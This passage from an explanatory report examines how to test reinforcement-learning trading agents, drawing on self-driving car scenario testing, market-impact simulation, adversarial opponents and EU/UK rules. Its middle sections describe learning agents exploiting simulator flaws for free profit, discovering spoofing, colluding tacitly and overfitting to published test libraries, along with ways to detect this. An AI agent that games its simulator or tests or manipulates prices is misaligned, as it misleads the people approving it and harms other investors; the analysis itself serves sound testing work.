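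Other researchers have added market impact in different ways. In *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025), simulated traders respond to recent buying and selling, and the peak impact grows with order size to the power of 0.55, close to a square root. In the thesis *Adaptive market making using reinforcement learning in a multi-agent market simulation*, Cho (2026) describes a simulated cryptocurrency exchange that responds to the agent while still following an outside price series. This could let a developer use a real day's prices in a market that still reacts to the agent. Cho reports that the simulator reproduces observed patterns of market impact.

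These results may not carry over to other kinds of markets. In *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model*, Ravagnani and Lillo still describe a realistic response to outside trades as "extremely challenging" to model.

### Traders that learn from past prices

In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, Zhang and Yu (2026) tried to model the other traders from data. They divided the price history of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index into rising, falling and mixed periods, and trained ten simulated traders on different periods. Each trader learned to copy the trades that looked good in hindsight. Instead of an order book, the simulation used another neural network, which learned to turn the ten traders' actions into the next price change. The agent under training then joined them, so its trades could also affect the price.

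Zhang and Yu tested the trained agent on 12 periods of real prices that it had not seen.

| Average result | Trained agent | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|
| Return over all 12 periods | 1.98% | 0.96% |
| Return in rising markets | 12.24% | 18.64% |
| Return in falling markets | −6.63% | −14.19% |
| Largest fall from a peak | −4.97% | −9.11% |

Much of the lower risk may come from holding less of the fund. An investor who kept half the money in cash would also have roughly halved the gains and losses, with returns of about 9.3% in rising markets and −7.1% in falling ones. The agent did somewhat better in both, but there were only 12 periods.

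All 12 tests were replay tests, so although the results suggest that training in the simulator was useful, they don't show that its simulated market impact was realistic. There is good reason to doubt that it was, because the network that sets the price learned from real price changes and the actions of ten invented traders, and had no data on what happens when an extra trader places a large order.

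A direct check would send orders of different sizes into the simulator and compare the price changes with those that follow real orders. The list of realism checks by Vyetrenko and colleagues includes a simpler one that needs only public data and measures how far prices move when buying outweighs selling. But news could both prompt the buying and raise the price, so a broker's records of its own orders would be better evidence.

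### Scenarios as rules of behaviour

The large-seller example used a fixed price path to keep the arithmetic simple. If the agent's orders can move the price, the developer has to fix the starting conditions and the other traders' rules instead:

| Part of the scenario | What the developer fixes |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The order book, recent volatility and the agent's 4,000 shares |
| Large seller | Each minute, sells as many shares as everyone else trades, up to 200,000 in total |
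| Other market makers | Withdraw 80% of their buy orders within a minute of the sale starting, and return when the spread is back to normal |
| Ordinary traders | How often they arrive and how they respond to the order book |

Two agents can then face different markets in the same scenario. The large seller matches the volume traded by everyone else, which is normally 10,000 shares a minute. If the agent sells its 4,000 shares in the first minute, that volume rises to 14,000 and the large seller sells 14,000 too. The agent has added 8,000 shares of selling to that minute, twice its own sale. If an agent stops trading instead, the large seller sells more slowly and the price probably falls less in the first minute.

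When the agent's orders move the market, "Sell before the price reaches 98" is no longer a fair pass criterion, because the agent's own sale may push the price there. The developer can still set limits on the agent's loss, its largest position and the number of shares it sells by market order. Similarly, if another car in a driving test is supposed to cut in 20 metres ahead of the test vehicle, the scenario has to trigger the move when the gap is 20 metres. If the car cut in after exactly ten seconds instead, it could end up behind a fast test vehicle.

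### Comparing agents that face different markets

Simulators use random numbers to set when ordinary traders arrive and what they do. A seed is a number that determines the random sequence, so a developer can repeat a run exactly by reusing it. Hafsi and Vittori show that prices in their simulated market take different paths with different seeds, even though the traders follow the same rules. If one agent is tested with more favorable seeds than another, it may look better than it is.

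The usual solution is to run both agents with the same seeds and compare their profits seed by seed. The benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose each agent's profit has a standard deviation of 100. With separate seeds, the difference between the two profits has a standard deviation of 141. If common seeds give the profits a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 45, and the developer needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

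Common seeds help less if all the simulated traders draw from one random sequence. Once one agent causes an extra event, every later number may go to a different trader, and the two runs soon have little in common. Giving each trader a separate sequence avoids this. The two markets will still diverge as the agents' orders change them, so the developer should measure the correlation between the runs instead of assuming it is high.

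The developer can also run each seed without the agent. If the price bottoms out at 97.0 without the agent and 96.6 with it, the agent deepened the fall by 0.4. Its profit alone would not show this, because an agent can protect itself in ways that harm other traders.

Noble and colleagues instead kept the strategy in the market and compared its profit with and without its trades in the simulator's memory. The difference shows how much money the strategy loses through its own impact. When its trades were left out, a strategy that traded on a price forecast earned more each time the researchers raised its position limit, but when they were included, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain position size. A developer who relied on the test without impact would have set the limit too high.

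### When moving the price pays

An agent can learn to move the price in a reactive simulator, but not in a replay test, where its orders don't change the recorded prices. Reinforcement learning will favour any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator gets the market's response wrong.

Suppose a developer applies the square-root rule to each order separately and makes the impact permanent, so that each order moves the price by 0.01 × √size. An order for 100 shares moves the price by 0.10, and one for 10,000 shares moves it by 1.00. Starting at a price of 100, the agent buys 10,000 shares in 100 equal orders, which pushes the price up to 110. If each order trades at the price it causes, the agent pays 105.05 per share on average. It then sells all the shares in one order at 109 and makes a profit of 39,500, without using any information about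 the share's value.

In a real market, splitting the order would not multiply its impact in this way, and part of the impact would fade. Noble and colleagues chose how their simulator's memory fades partly to agree with a theory that rules out such free profits. A developer can look for similar flaws by having a simple program buy and sell the same number of shares in many patterns. If any pattern makes money on average without a forecast, an agent may learn to exploit it.

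Other tricks could work on real traders. *Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books* (2016) describes how a single large buy order can start a feedback loop. Other traders take the long queue of buyers as a sign that the price will rise, so they raise the prices of their own orders, which makes demand look even stronger. An agent could post such an order, sell at the higher price and then cancel the order. This is called spoofing, and US law forbids it. The simulated traders of Noble and colleagues also respond to the balance between buyers and sellers, so an agent tested with them might discover spoofing without being programmed to do it. It would work on those traders every time because they follow fixed rules, though real traders might learn to ignore such orders.

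Comparing runs with and without the agent's own impact can help detect market manipulation. Impact is normally a cost, so an agent should earn less when the simulator includes it. If the agent earns more, it is probably making money by moving the price. The run without impact has to switch off the market's response to the agent's quotes as well as its trades, or the comparison would miss spoofing.

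The reward can also discourage such tricks. To profit from moving the price, an agent usually has to hold shares while the price rises, or owe them while it falls. Spooner and Savani's reward removes part of any gain from holding inventory, so it would weaken the incentive to move the price.

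## What changes when counterparties learn to exploit the agent?

Most reactive simulators fill the market with traders that respond to the agent by fixed rules. These traders may lower their prices when the agent sells, but they respond to the thousandth sale the same way as to the first. Real traders can also adapt by noticing a habit in the agent and changing their own rules to profit from it.

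Suppose a market maker offers the best prices in the order book, bidding 99.99 and asking 100.01 for 1,000 shares each way. After five purchases in a row, it lowers both quotes by 0.05 because the selling may reflect bad news. After five sales in a row, it raises them by 0.05. A trader who has worked this out sells to it five times at 99.99, waits for the quotes to drop to 99.94 and 99.96, and buys the 5,000 shares back at 99.96.

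trader's gain per share = drop in the quotes − spread = 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03

The trader makes 150 from the market maker. The quotes are then back where they started, so the trader can do it again. If the simulated traders buy and sell at random, the market maker earns an average of 10 per trade, so its habit looks harmless no matter how many simulations the developer runs.

### Pedestrians and drivers adapt too

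Road users also learn what a self-driving car will do. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who gives way at a crosswalk. Both sides want to go first, but a collision is far worse than waiting. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 from going first and loses 10,000 from being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the driver won't stop is below about 1 in 10,000. Few people are that sure a human driver will stop, but they could be that sure of a car that avoids every risk. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians could "act with impunity" and that this would slow the cars down in cities.

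*Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people in which pedestrians said they were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. The survey shows only what people expect to do. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines behaviour on real roads, comparing cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with cut-ins in front of human drivers nearby.

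| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in median gap remained when the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds, but it doesn't prove that drivers were taking advantage of the Waymo cars. The cars cutting in were usually faster, so most gaps were already growing, and a short gap is less dangerous when the car in front is pulling away. The Waymo cars also left more room ahead, which may have changed how people merged.

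Waymo has in turn been making its cars "confidently assertive", a senior director of product management told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Driving developers therefore can't assume that other road users will always behave as they did in old recordings.

Still, a driver who cuts in gains only a few seconds and risks a crash, whereas the trader in the example gains exactly what the market maker loses.

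### Selling ahead of a forced seller

A trader can also profit from knowing that someone else will have to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled a market with a few large traders and many long-term investors. The long-term investors hold whatever shares the large traders don't, and they want a lower price for holding more. In the researchers' numerical example there are 40 shares and two large traders, each of whom can hold up to 10:

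price = 140 − (40 − shares held by the two large traders)

Each starts with 8 shares. One of them then has to sell everything, and the other knows it.

| Stage | Forced seller holds | Other trader holds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 116 |
| Both have sold | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The other trader has bought back | 0 | 10 | 110 |

The other trader sells at the same time as the forced seller and buys back once the forced seller has finished. Both sell at an average price of 108. If the other trader waited, the price would fall only to 108, and the forced seller would receive an average of 112. The other trader's selling therefore costs the forced seller 4 a share, or 32 in total.

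The other trader gains the same 32. It receives 864 for its 8 shares and pays 1,050 for 10, so it ends with two extra shares at a net cost of 186. If it had waited and then bought two shares, it would have paid 218.

Predatory trading works less well when several traders try it, because each wants to buy back before the others do. If the other large traders have enough spare capital, they start buying immediately and the price doesn't overshoot. Brunnermeier and Pedersen find predation profitable when the forced seller's position is large compared with what the other large traders can buy.

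By that standard, the example market maker is probably safe on its own, because it holds at most 10,000 shares, which is one minute's normal trading. But if twenty firms run similar agents with similar limits, they might together have to sell 200,000. A written rule such as "sell everything when volatility doubles" would make that sale easy to predict. In the model, a trader can profit by pushing another into a forced sale, so someone might try to raise volatility just enough to trigger the rule. An operational design domain therefore needs exits that still work when other traders know about them.

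Tests on ordinary days would probably miss this behaviour. Brunnermeier and Pedersen warn that a trader who estimates the cost of selling from normal conditions may underestimate it in an emergency. In their example, the forced sale of 8 shares lowers the price by 16, twice as much as it would without the predator. In the model in Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan's *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, such episodes are rare because large traders will meet again and so usually refrain from exploiting each other. This cooperation breaks down when the stakes are high. If real markets work this way, a scenario library built from recordings would contain mostly cooperative periods.

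### Opponents that train against the agent

A developer can look for exploitable habits by keeping the agent fixed and training another trader against it. Spooner and Savani's adversary chose market conditions such as the drift, but this opponent has to place orders and pay for its trades. If the opponent is rewarded only for the agent's losses, it may find attacks that would bankrupt any real attacker. Rewarding the opponent for its own profit after costs gives more realistic results.

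The developer can then plot the agent's profit against the opponent's training time. If the profit is still falling when training stops, the agent's weakness may be worse than the test shows. Even if the opponent finds no way to exploit the agent, a cleverer one might. Some attackers may also mislead a learned agent by spoofing, which means placing orders they intend to cancel, so the opponent should be able to place and cancel orders as well as trade.

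Other learning traders can hurt an agent without trying to. Fernández Vicente, Fernández Rebollo and García Polo (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning Market Makers in a Multi-Agent Simulated Stock Market*, had market makers compete for investors who always chose the best price. When only one market maker was learning, it earned an average of $159,000 per simulated two-hour session. When three learned together, one earned $129,000 and the others lost $45,000 and $5,000.

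The researchers then took two trained market makers, stopped their learning and put them in a market with a new one that was still learning.

| Market maker | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained as the only learner | $780,000 | $1,442,000 |
| Fixed, trained among other learners | $165,000 | $742,000 |
| Still learning | $121,000 | $138,000 |

The fixed market maker trained as the only learner made the most on average, but it lost about $8.2 million in its worst session. The one trained among other learners made less once the newcomer improved. Fernández Vicente and colleagues conclude that agents should keep learning. That may steady their profits, but it creates a problem for testing, because learning changes an agent after it has passed its tests and been approved.

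The opponents can include investors as well as market makers. In *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator*, Ardon, Vadori and colleagues (2021) trained both together. Some market makers aimed mainly for profit and others for market share, while some investors aimed for profit and others had a set amount to trade. The market makers learned to adjust their prices to the kind of investor they faced, and the investors learned to respond to different pricing. A tester could use a population like this to see how an agent copes with opponents that have different objectives.

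### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The developer doesn't have to design an opponent, and the opponents get better as the agent does. Teurlings tried this for market making in a thesis, adding earlier versions of the agent to the simulated order book.

Teurlings found that soft actor-critic could not cope with opponents that kept changing. Proximal policy optimization looked more promising but learned nothing useful in the time available. A quote that earns money against one version of an opponent may lose money against the next, so the agent's past experience becomes misleading. Longer training might help, and one thesis isn't enough to rule out training against changing opponents.

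Even successful self-play would not cover every type of counterparty. A market maker trained against copies of itself would learn to compete for orders, but it might never encounter a large seller or a trader who sells ahead of one. The developer would have to train those opponents separately.

### When the better agent earns less

Suppose a firm wants to replace its old agent with a new one. Another trader can either trade normally or look for weaknesses in the firm's agent, which takes effort. The table shows invented daily profits.

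| | Other trader trades normally | Other trader hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | Firm 5, other trader 5 | Firm 0, other trader 3 |
| New agent | Firm 8, other trader 4 | Firm 1, other trader 6 |

Today the firm uses the old agent. The other trader does better by trading normally, so the firm earns 5. In a test against the other trader's current behaviour, the new agent earns 8 and passes easily. After the firm deploys it, hunting becomes worthwhile for the other trader, who then earns 6 instead of 4, and the firm's profit falls to 1.

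This outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The new agent does better than the old one against both a normal trader and a hunter, so any test that gives both agents the same opponent will favour the new one. The right comparison gives each agent an opponent that has had time to adapt to it, and the old agent wins that comparison by 5 to 1. The firm would do better to keep the old agent, provided it can stick to that decision for long enough.

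Real markets have many traders and possible strategies, so nobody can write the whole table down. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers fill in part of it by simulation. Mascioli, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this in the following steps:

1. Start with a list that contains only an existing strategy.
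2. Simulate the combinations of strategies on the list, record the profits and calculate an equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against traders who follow that equilibrium.
4. Add the new agent to the list and repeat, until new agents earn hardly any more than the existing ones.

The market had 25 traders, who all started with a simple rule that asks for a random profit on each trade. A learned agent with memory earned 1,402 against 24 of these traders, compared with 1,259 for the simple rule. The researchers then let two traders choose from the growing list of strategies. As soon as the list included a learned agent, the simple rule dropped out of the equilibrium. After a few rounds, further training brought almost no extra profit.

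So today's population can stop being a fair test as soon as a better agent arrives. But the other 23 traders kept the simple rule, and Mascioli and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the gains stopped so quickly. Letting all 25 choose their strategies would take much more computation. With five strategies, two interchangeable traders can form 15 combinations, while 25 can form 23,751. The method also covers only the strategies on the list, so it can't reveal an attack that none of the trained agents discovered.

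### Profits above the competitive level

Learning traders may also stop competing with each other. A simplified example shows why they would want to. Two speculators know that a share is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1. Both pay the final price.

| Units bought | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each | 8 | 16 | 16 |
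| 3 each | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| A buys 4.5, B buys 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

If each does the best it can given what the other buys, both buy 4 units. They would earn more by buying 3 each, as a cartel would, but then either could gain by buying more. They can deter this by going back to 4 units for a while whenever the price rises too far. If A buys more, it gains an extra 2.25 once but loses 2 in each period of punishment, so two periods make buying more unprofitable.

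Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple reinforcement-learning traders can arrive at this arrangement without communicating or being programmed to cooperate. Each trader kept a table of how well each order size had worked in each situation, including after high or low prices, and updated it after every trade. The traders learned to trade cautiously after moderate price changes and aggressively after large ones, which has the same effect as a punishment.

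The arrangement depends on prices that reveal what the other traders did. If random orders often move the price by 5, a rise of 7.5 instead of 6 doesn't show that anyone deviated from it. Yet profits stayed above the competitive level in noisy markets too, for a different reason. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average, but a trader's first attempt loses 40. The trader rates large orders as bad and rarely tries them again, so it never corrects the mistake. If the first attempt had earned 60, the trader would have kept placing large orders until its estimate fell to 10. Over time, all the traders become too cautious, which raises profits for all of them. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that collusive profits appeared at low and high levels of noise but not in between.

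The word "collusion" is controversial. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that traders can't collude without an agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues themselves say that the excessive caution in noisy markets may not count as collusion as earlier researchers defined it. The label matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it matters less to other investors, because in both cases the market became less liquid and prices contained less information. In the example above, the price should rise by 12 but rises by only 6, compared with 8 under competition.

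Agents that take part in such an arrangement earn more for their owners, so a test based on profit would reward them. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is not enough. A developer could run several copies together and compare their profits with the competitive level, or force one copy to trade more for a single period and see whether the others retaliate. This second test would expose the punishment strategy but not the excessive caution.

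Researchers don't know how often this happens in real markets because they lack data on which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein expects the simulated results to carry over because algorithms cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. But real markets may differ from the simulated one. Dou and colleagues' simulated traders learned together in a market whose basic conditions never changed, and they colluded less when there were more of them.

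A follow-up by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, studies algorithms that can plan ahead. The algorithms learned to buy together, push the price above the share's value and then sell to traders who follow trends. A test with only one such agent might never reveal this pattern, because it takes several traders to produce it.

### Can developers train to a published library?

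If a scenario library for trading agents existed, developers would train on it. If it contained only the concrete version of the large-seller scenario, which has no bad news, an agent could learn to keep buying as the price falls and pass every time. It could then lose heavily when a real sale followed bad news. Nobody has tested this on an actual library, but Teurlings' soft actor-critic agents did worse in new scenarios after training in a single market. Mascioli and colleagues also warn that their learned agents may fit their training conditions too closely.

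An exchange or regulator could publish the functional scenarios and keep the concrete ones secret. Developers would then know to prepare for a large seller without knowing its size or speed. But a developer who can submit an agent repeatedly will gradually learn what the hidden tests contain. Firms also need a way to challenge an unfair test, such as one no market maker could survive, and they can't do that without seeing it.

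Alternatively, the tester could draw new values from the logical scenario for each attempt. Memorizing old tests would no longer help, and an agent that trained across the whole range would have learned something useful. But luck would play a larger part. An agent with a 10% chance of passing each time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, so the tester would have to limit the number of attempts or count all the results. New values also make it harder to compare two versions of an agent. A developer could keep a fixed public set for comparisons and use fresh draws for approval, then publish those draws so that firms can check them.

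Opponents can also read a published scenario library. If every approved agent must halve its orders when volatility doubles, other traders know in advance what will trigger the cut. Brunnermeier and Pedersen make a similar point that detailed disclosures by large investors could help predatory traders, which they see as an argument against very strict disclosure rules. A regulator could therefore publish the kinds of situation an agent must handle but keep each firm's exact limits confidential.

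Keeping the agent's limits secret helps only for a while, because traders can also learn them by watching the agent. Using new random values in the simulation doesn't solve this either if the simulated opponents always follow the same rules. The tester would have to train new opponents against each version of the agent and retrain them while that version is in use.

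## What takes the place of the test track and the public road?

Trained opponents make a simulated market harsher, but the developer still has to check whether it resembles the real one. Driving developers can check a simulator by running a real car on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. A trading firm can't close off a market and ask real traders to react to its agent, so it has to collect the same evidence from several weaker tests.

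### Five kinds of evidence about a car

A UN working group on automated vehicles is developing a general procedure called the New Assessment/Test Method. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe its five "pillars":

- simulation
- physical tests on a closed track
- tests on public roads
- an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, tools and safety management
- monitoring of the vehicles once they are in service

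Simulation covers many scenarios quickly and safely, but its results depend on the models behind it. Track tests use the real car but can cover only a few scenarios. Public-road tests use real traffic, which the developer can't control. Monitoring matters because a vehicle's behavior can change after approval, as it did when a software update made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

The manufacturer combines the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle meets the legal requirements. UN Regulation 157 sets minimum following distances, and for these the manufacturer only has to list which tests the vehicle passed. It also forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so the manufacturer first has to argue which collisions those are. Trading has both kinds of requirement. A developer can check in every run that the agent holds at most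 10,000 shares, but showing that the agent "does not contribute to a disorderly market" requires an argument about what would have happened without it.

Op den Camp and de Gelder add that test results have value only if the manufacturer has also validated the tools that produced them. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, formalizes this as a credibility assessment for simulation tools. The assessment covers five properties, which the last column of the table adapts to an order-book simulator.

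| Property | For a driving simulator | For an order-book simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can it simulate, and what can't it? | Does it include halts, auctions and the reactions of other traders? |
| Accuracy | How closely does it match real measurements? | Do prices move as far after a simulated order as after a real one? |
| Correctness | Are the code and the data sound? | Does it match orders in the same sequence as the exchange? |
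| Usability | What training do its users need? | Can the testers recognise a profit that comes from a flaw in the simulator? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this vehicle and its operational design domain? | Does it stay accurate at the highest volatility in the agent's domain? |

A simulator can be credible for one purpose and not for another. Noble and colleagues' simulator produces too few large price changes. A firm could reasonably use it to compare two market makers on a normal day, but not to show that either would survive a crash.

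### Seven tests with a dummy pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment that compared simulated and real results directly. The simulation used a detailed digital copy of a test site in California. In the scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and then walks on. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres before hesitating, and waits for 1 to 3 seconds. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so the margin in front of the car was only 0.4 metres.

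The researchers simulated 1,294 concrete versions, of which about 2% were unsafe. They chose seven for the track and ran each several times with a real car and a dummy.

| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
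| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The marginal tests were safe in simulation but had start times and walking distances close to those of unsafe ones. Of the eight track runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of tests that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe.

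These are small numbers. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one failure among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. But the simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. If they had picked versions at random, the car would probably have passed safely in most of those runs.

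The simulation was much worse at predicting distances. In one marginal test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the dummy, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. Some of the difference arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the dummy's actual movements. The simulated and real paths of the car still differed by about a metre on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres.

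They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe runs. In four, the driving software kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going first. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The software dates from January 2019, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how today's cars would perform.

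A trading firm could copy the second round of simulations. After a day of live trading, it would replay the recorded order book and the agent's actual orders in its simulator and compare the simulated fills and price changes with the real ones. If the simulator filled far more of the agent's quotes than the exchange did, the firm would know that its simulated profits were too high.

### How well does a backtest predict later results?

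Finance researchers have compared tests with later results for many more strategies, but most of these tests were backtests. In 2016, Wiecki and colleagues examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where users designed and tested trading algorithms. They compared each strategy's backtest with its results over at least six months after its author finished it.

The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio, so choosing strategies by it would have been little better than picking at random. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were better predictors. The more backtests an author had run, the further the later results tended to fall short of the backtest.

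Luck alone can produce this last pattern. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a strategy, none of which has a real advantage. Over one year, each version's Sharpe ratio will typically be about 1 above or below zero, and the best of the 100 will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 if the results are independent. The developer then launches that version, whose expected Sharpe ratio is still zero.

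The later results in Wiecki and colleagues' study also came from simulated trading, so market impact did not cause the shortfall. Live results could be even worse for a strategy that trades in large amounts. In the newer comparison of nearly 1,700 investment strategies, returns also fell after launch. A high backtested profit is therefore weak evidence of future profit, and developers would do better to use backtests mainly to reject bad agents and estimate risk.

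### Paper trading and exchange test systems

Each pillar of the driving method has a rough counterpart in trading:

| For a car | For a trading agent | Main weakness in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Replay tests and reactive simulators | Other traders don't react, or react in ways the developer had to guess |
| Closed track | Paper trading and the exchange's test system | Real traders never see the agent's orders |
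| Public road | Live trading with small orders | Small orders reveal little about large ones |
| Audit | Internal review and approval | The firm judges its own work |
| Monitoring in service | Live monitoring of orders, positions and losses | Nobody can observe what the market would have done without the agent |

In paper trading, the agent receives live prices but sends its orders to a simulated account. Unlike in a backtest, the developer can't tune the agent to the test prices, and a language model can't remember them from its training data, because they don't exist yet. Data can also arrive late or go missing, as in live trading.

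But paper trading has the same limitation as replay: the agent's orders don't affect the market. Other traders can't see those orders, so they can't learn to exploit the agent. For a market maker, even the fills are guesses. Suppose the agent places a paper order to buy 1,000 shares behind 5,000 real ones, and 5,500 shares then trade at that price. The agent would have bought 500 shares if none of the orders ahead of it were cancelled, and all 1,000 if at least 500 shares ahead of it were cancelled first.

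An exchange's test system accepts real messages from the agent's software, so it can show whether the agent formats its orders correctly and handles a rejection. It is less useful for testing the agent's behaviour, because the other orders in it don't come from people risking money. It also tests only the software that the firm connects to it, so Knight could have passed every check by connecting one of its seven correctly updated servers.

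### How much can small live orders reveal?

Live trading with small orders finally includes real fills and real market impact. However, the impact of a small order is hard to measure. Take the example share, which has a daily volume of 5 million, and assume a daily volatility of 2%. According to the square-root rule, a market order for 100 shares moves the price by about 0.009%. In an ordinary minute, the price moves by about 0.09% anyway. To measure the impact to within 20%, the firm has to average over many orders:

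number of orders = (ordinary price move / (0.2 × impact))² = (0.09 / 0.0018)² = 2,500

The firm then has to predict the price impact when the agent sells its maximum position of 10,000 shares, 100 times the size of the measured order. If impact grows with the square root of order size, it will be ten times as large, or about 0.09%. If impact grows in proportion to order size, it will be 0.9%. Both assumptions fit the measurement at 100 shares.

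Adding a second small size doesn't help much. For 200 shares, the two rules predict 0.013% and 0.018%. The firm would need about 5,800 orders of each size to make that gap twice the statistical error.

It would do better to double the order size in stages. At each stage, the two rules' predictions for the next stage differ by only 41%, and the effects of larger orders are easier to distinguish from ordinary price movements. At 1,600 shares, about 160 orders are enough for the same precision. If the square-root rule is right, going from 100 to 10,000 shares would take about 5,000 orders. At one a minute, that is ten trading days, though orders so close together would disturb each other's measurements.

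Staged deployment has two weaknesses that sending more orders can't fix. If the market stays calm during all the stages, the firm still won't know what a sale of 10,000 shares does when 80% of the other buyers have left. Small orders may also not attract the traders who would exploit the agent. The trader who made 150 by selling to the market maker five times would make only 15 if the quotes were for 100 shares instead of 1,000, which may not be worth the effort of studying the agent. The exploitation might begin only after the firm finishes testing.

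Developers of self-driving cars have less of a scaling problem, because a single test car weighs as much as any car in the fleet. Their scaling problems come from the number of cars, as Waymo found when hundreds of its cars sent requests for help during the San Francisco power cut.

### What European and UK rules already require

Financial firms already have to do much of this. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to test a trading algorithm before they deploy it or change it substantially. The tests have to ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Someone appointed by senior management must then approve the release.

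| Existing duty | What driving practice could add |
|---|---|
| Test away from live trading, and check that the software works with each exchange's system | Evidence that the simulated market behaves like the real one |
| Before deployment, limit the number of instruments and exchanges, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders | A rule for raising the limits, based on measured fills and impact |
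| Run an annual stress test with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months | Scenarios that test the agent's decisions |
| Monitor trading in real time | Regular comparisons of live results with the simulator's predictions |
| Review and validate algorithms and controls every year | An independent check of the evidence |

A scenario library would help most with the third row. Doubling the volume of messages tests whether the firm's computers can cope, but an agent could pass that test and still keep buying shares as the price collapses. The general duty to keep working in stressed markets covers that failure, but the regulation doesn't provide scenarios for testing it.

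A new "operational design domain" rule that only required firms to set position limits and watch for breaches would mostly repeat existing requirements. To add something, it would have to make firms define the market conditions for which they had tested the agent and show that the agent can leave those conditions safely.

The UK kept the EU requirements when it left the EU. Its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, also issued supervisory statement SS5/18 on algorithmic trading in 2018. The regulator expects firms to keep an inventory of their algorithms, test them and approve them through a formal process. A new rule requiring a list of agents and a named approver would therefore add little.

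The largest difference is who gives final approval. In the European system for automated vehicles, an authority approves the vehicle. A trading firm approves its own algorithms, although its regulator can ask for details. Approving every version of an agent that changes weekly would be slow and expensive for a regulator. The regulator could instead examine how the firm validates its simulator and decides when to retest.

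Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how an authority can publish an "acceptable means of compliance", a procedure that it recognises as meeting a rule. A manufacturer can use a different procedure if it shows that the result is equally safe. Similarly, a financial regulator could publish a procedure for comparing simulated market impact with real impact, and a firm with better data could propose its own.

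### Jonathan Hall's proposals for testing

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech given in May 2024, the Bank of England's Jonathan Hall suggested how testing might change for agents that learn (Hall, 2024). He discussed "deep trading agents", which use large neural networks to choose and carry out trades. He stressed that the risks concerned possible future systems and that trading firms were being cautious.

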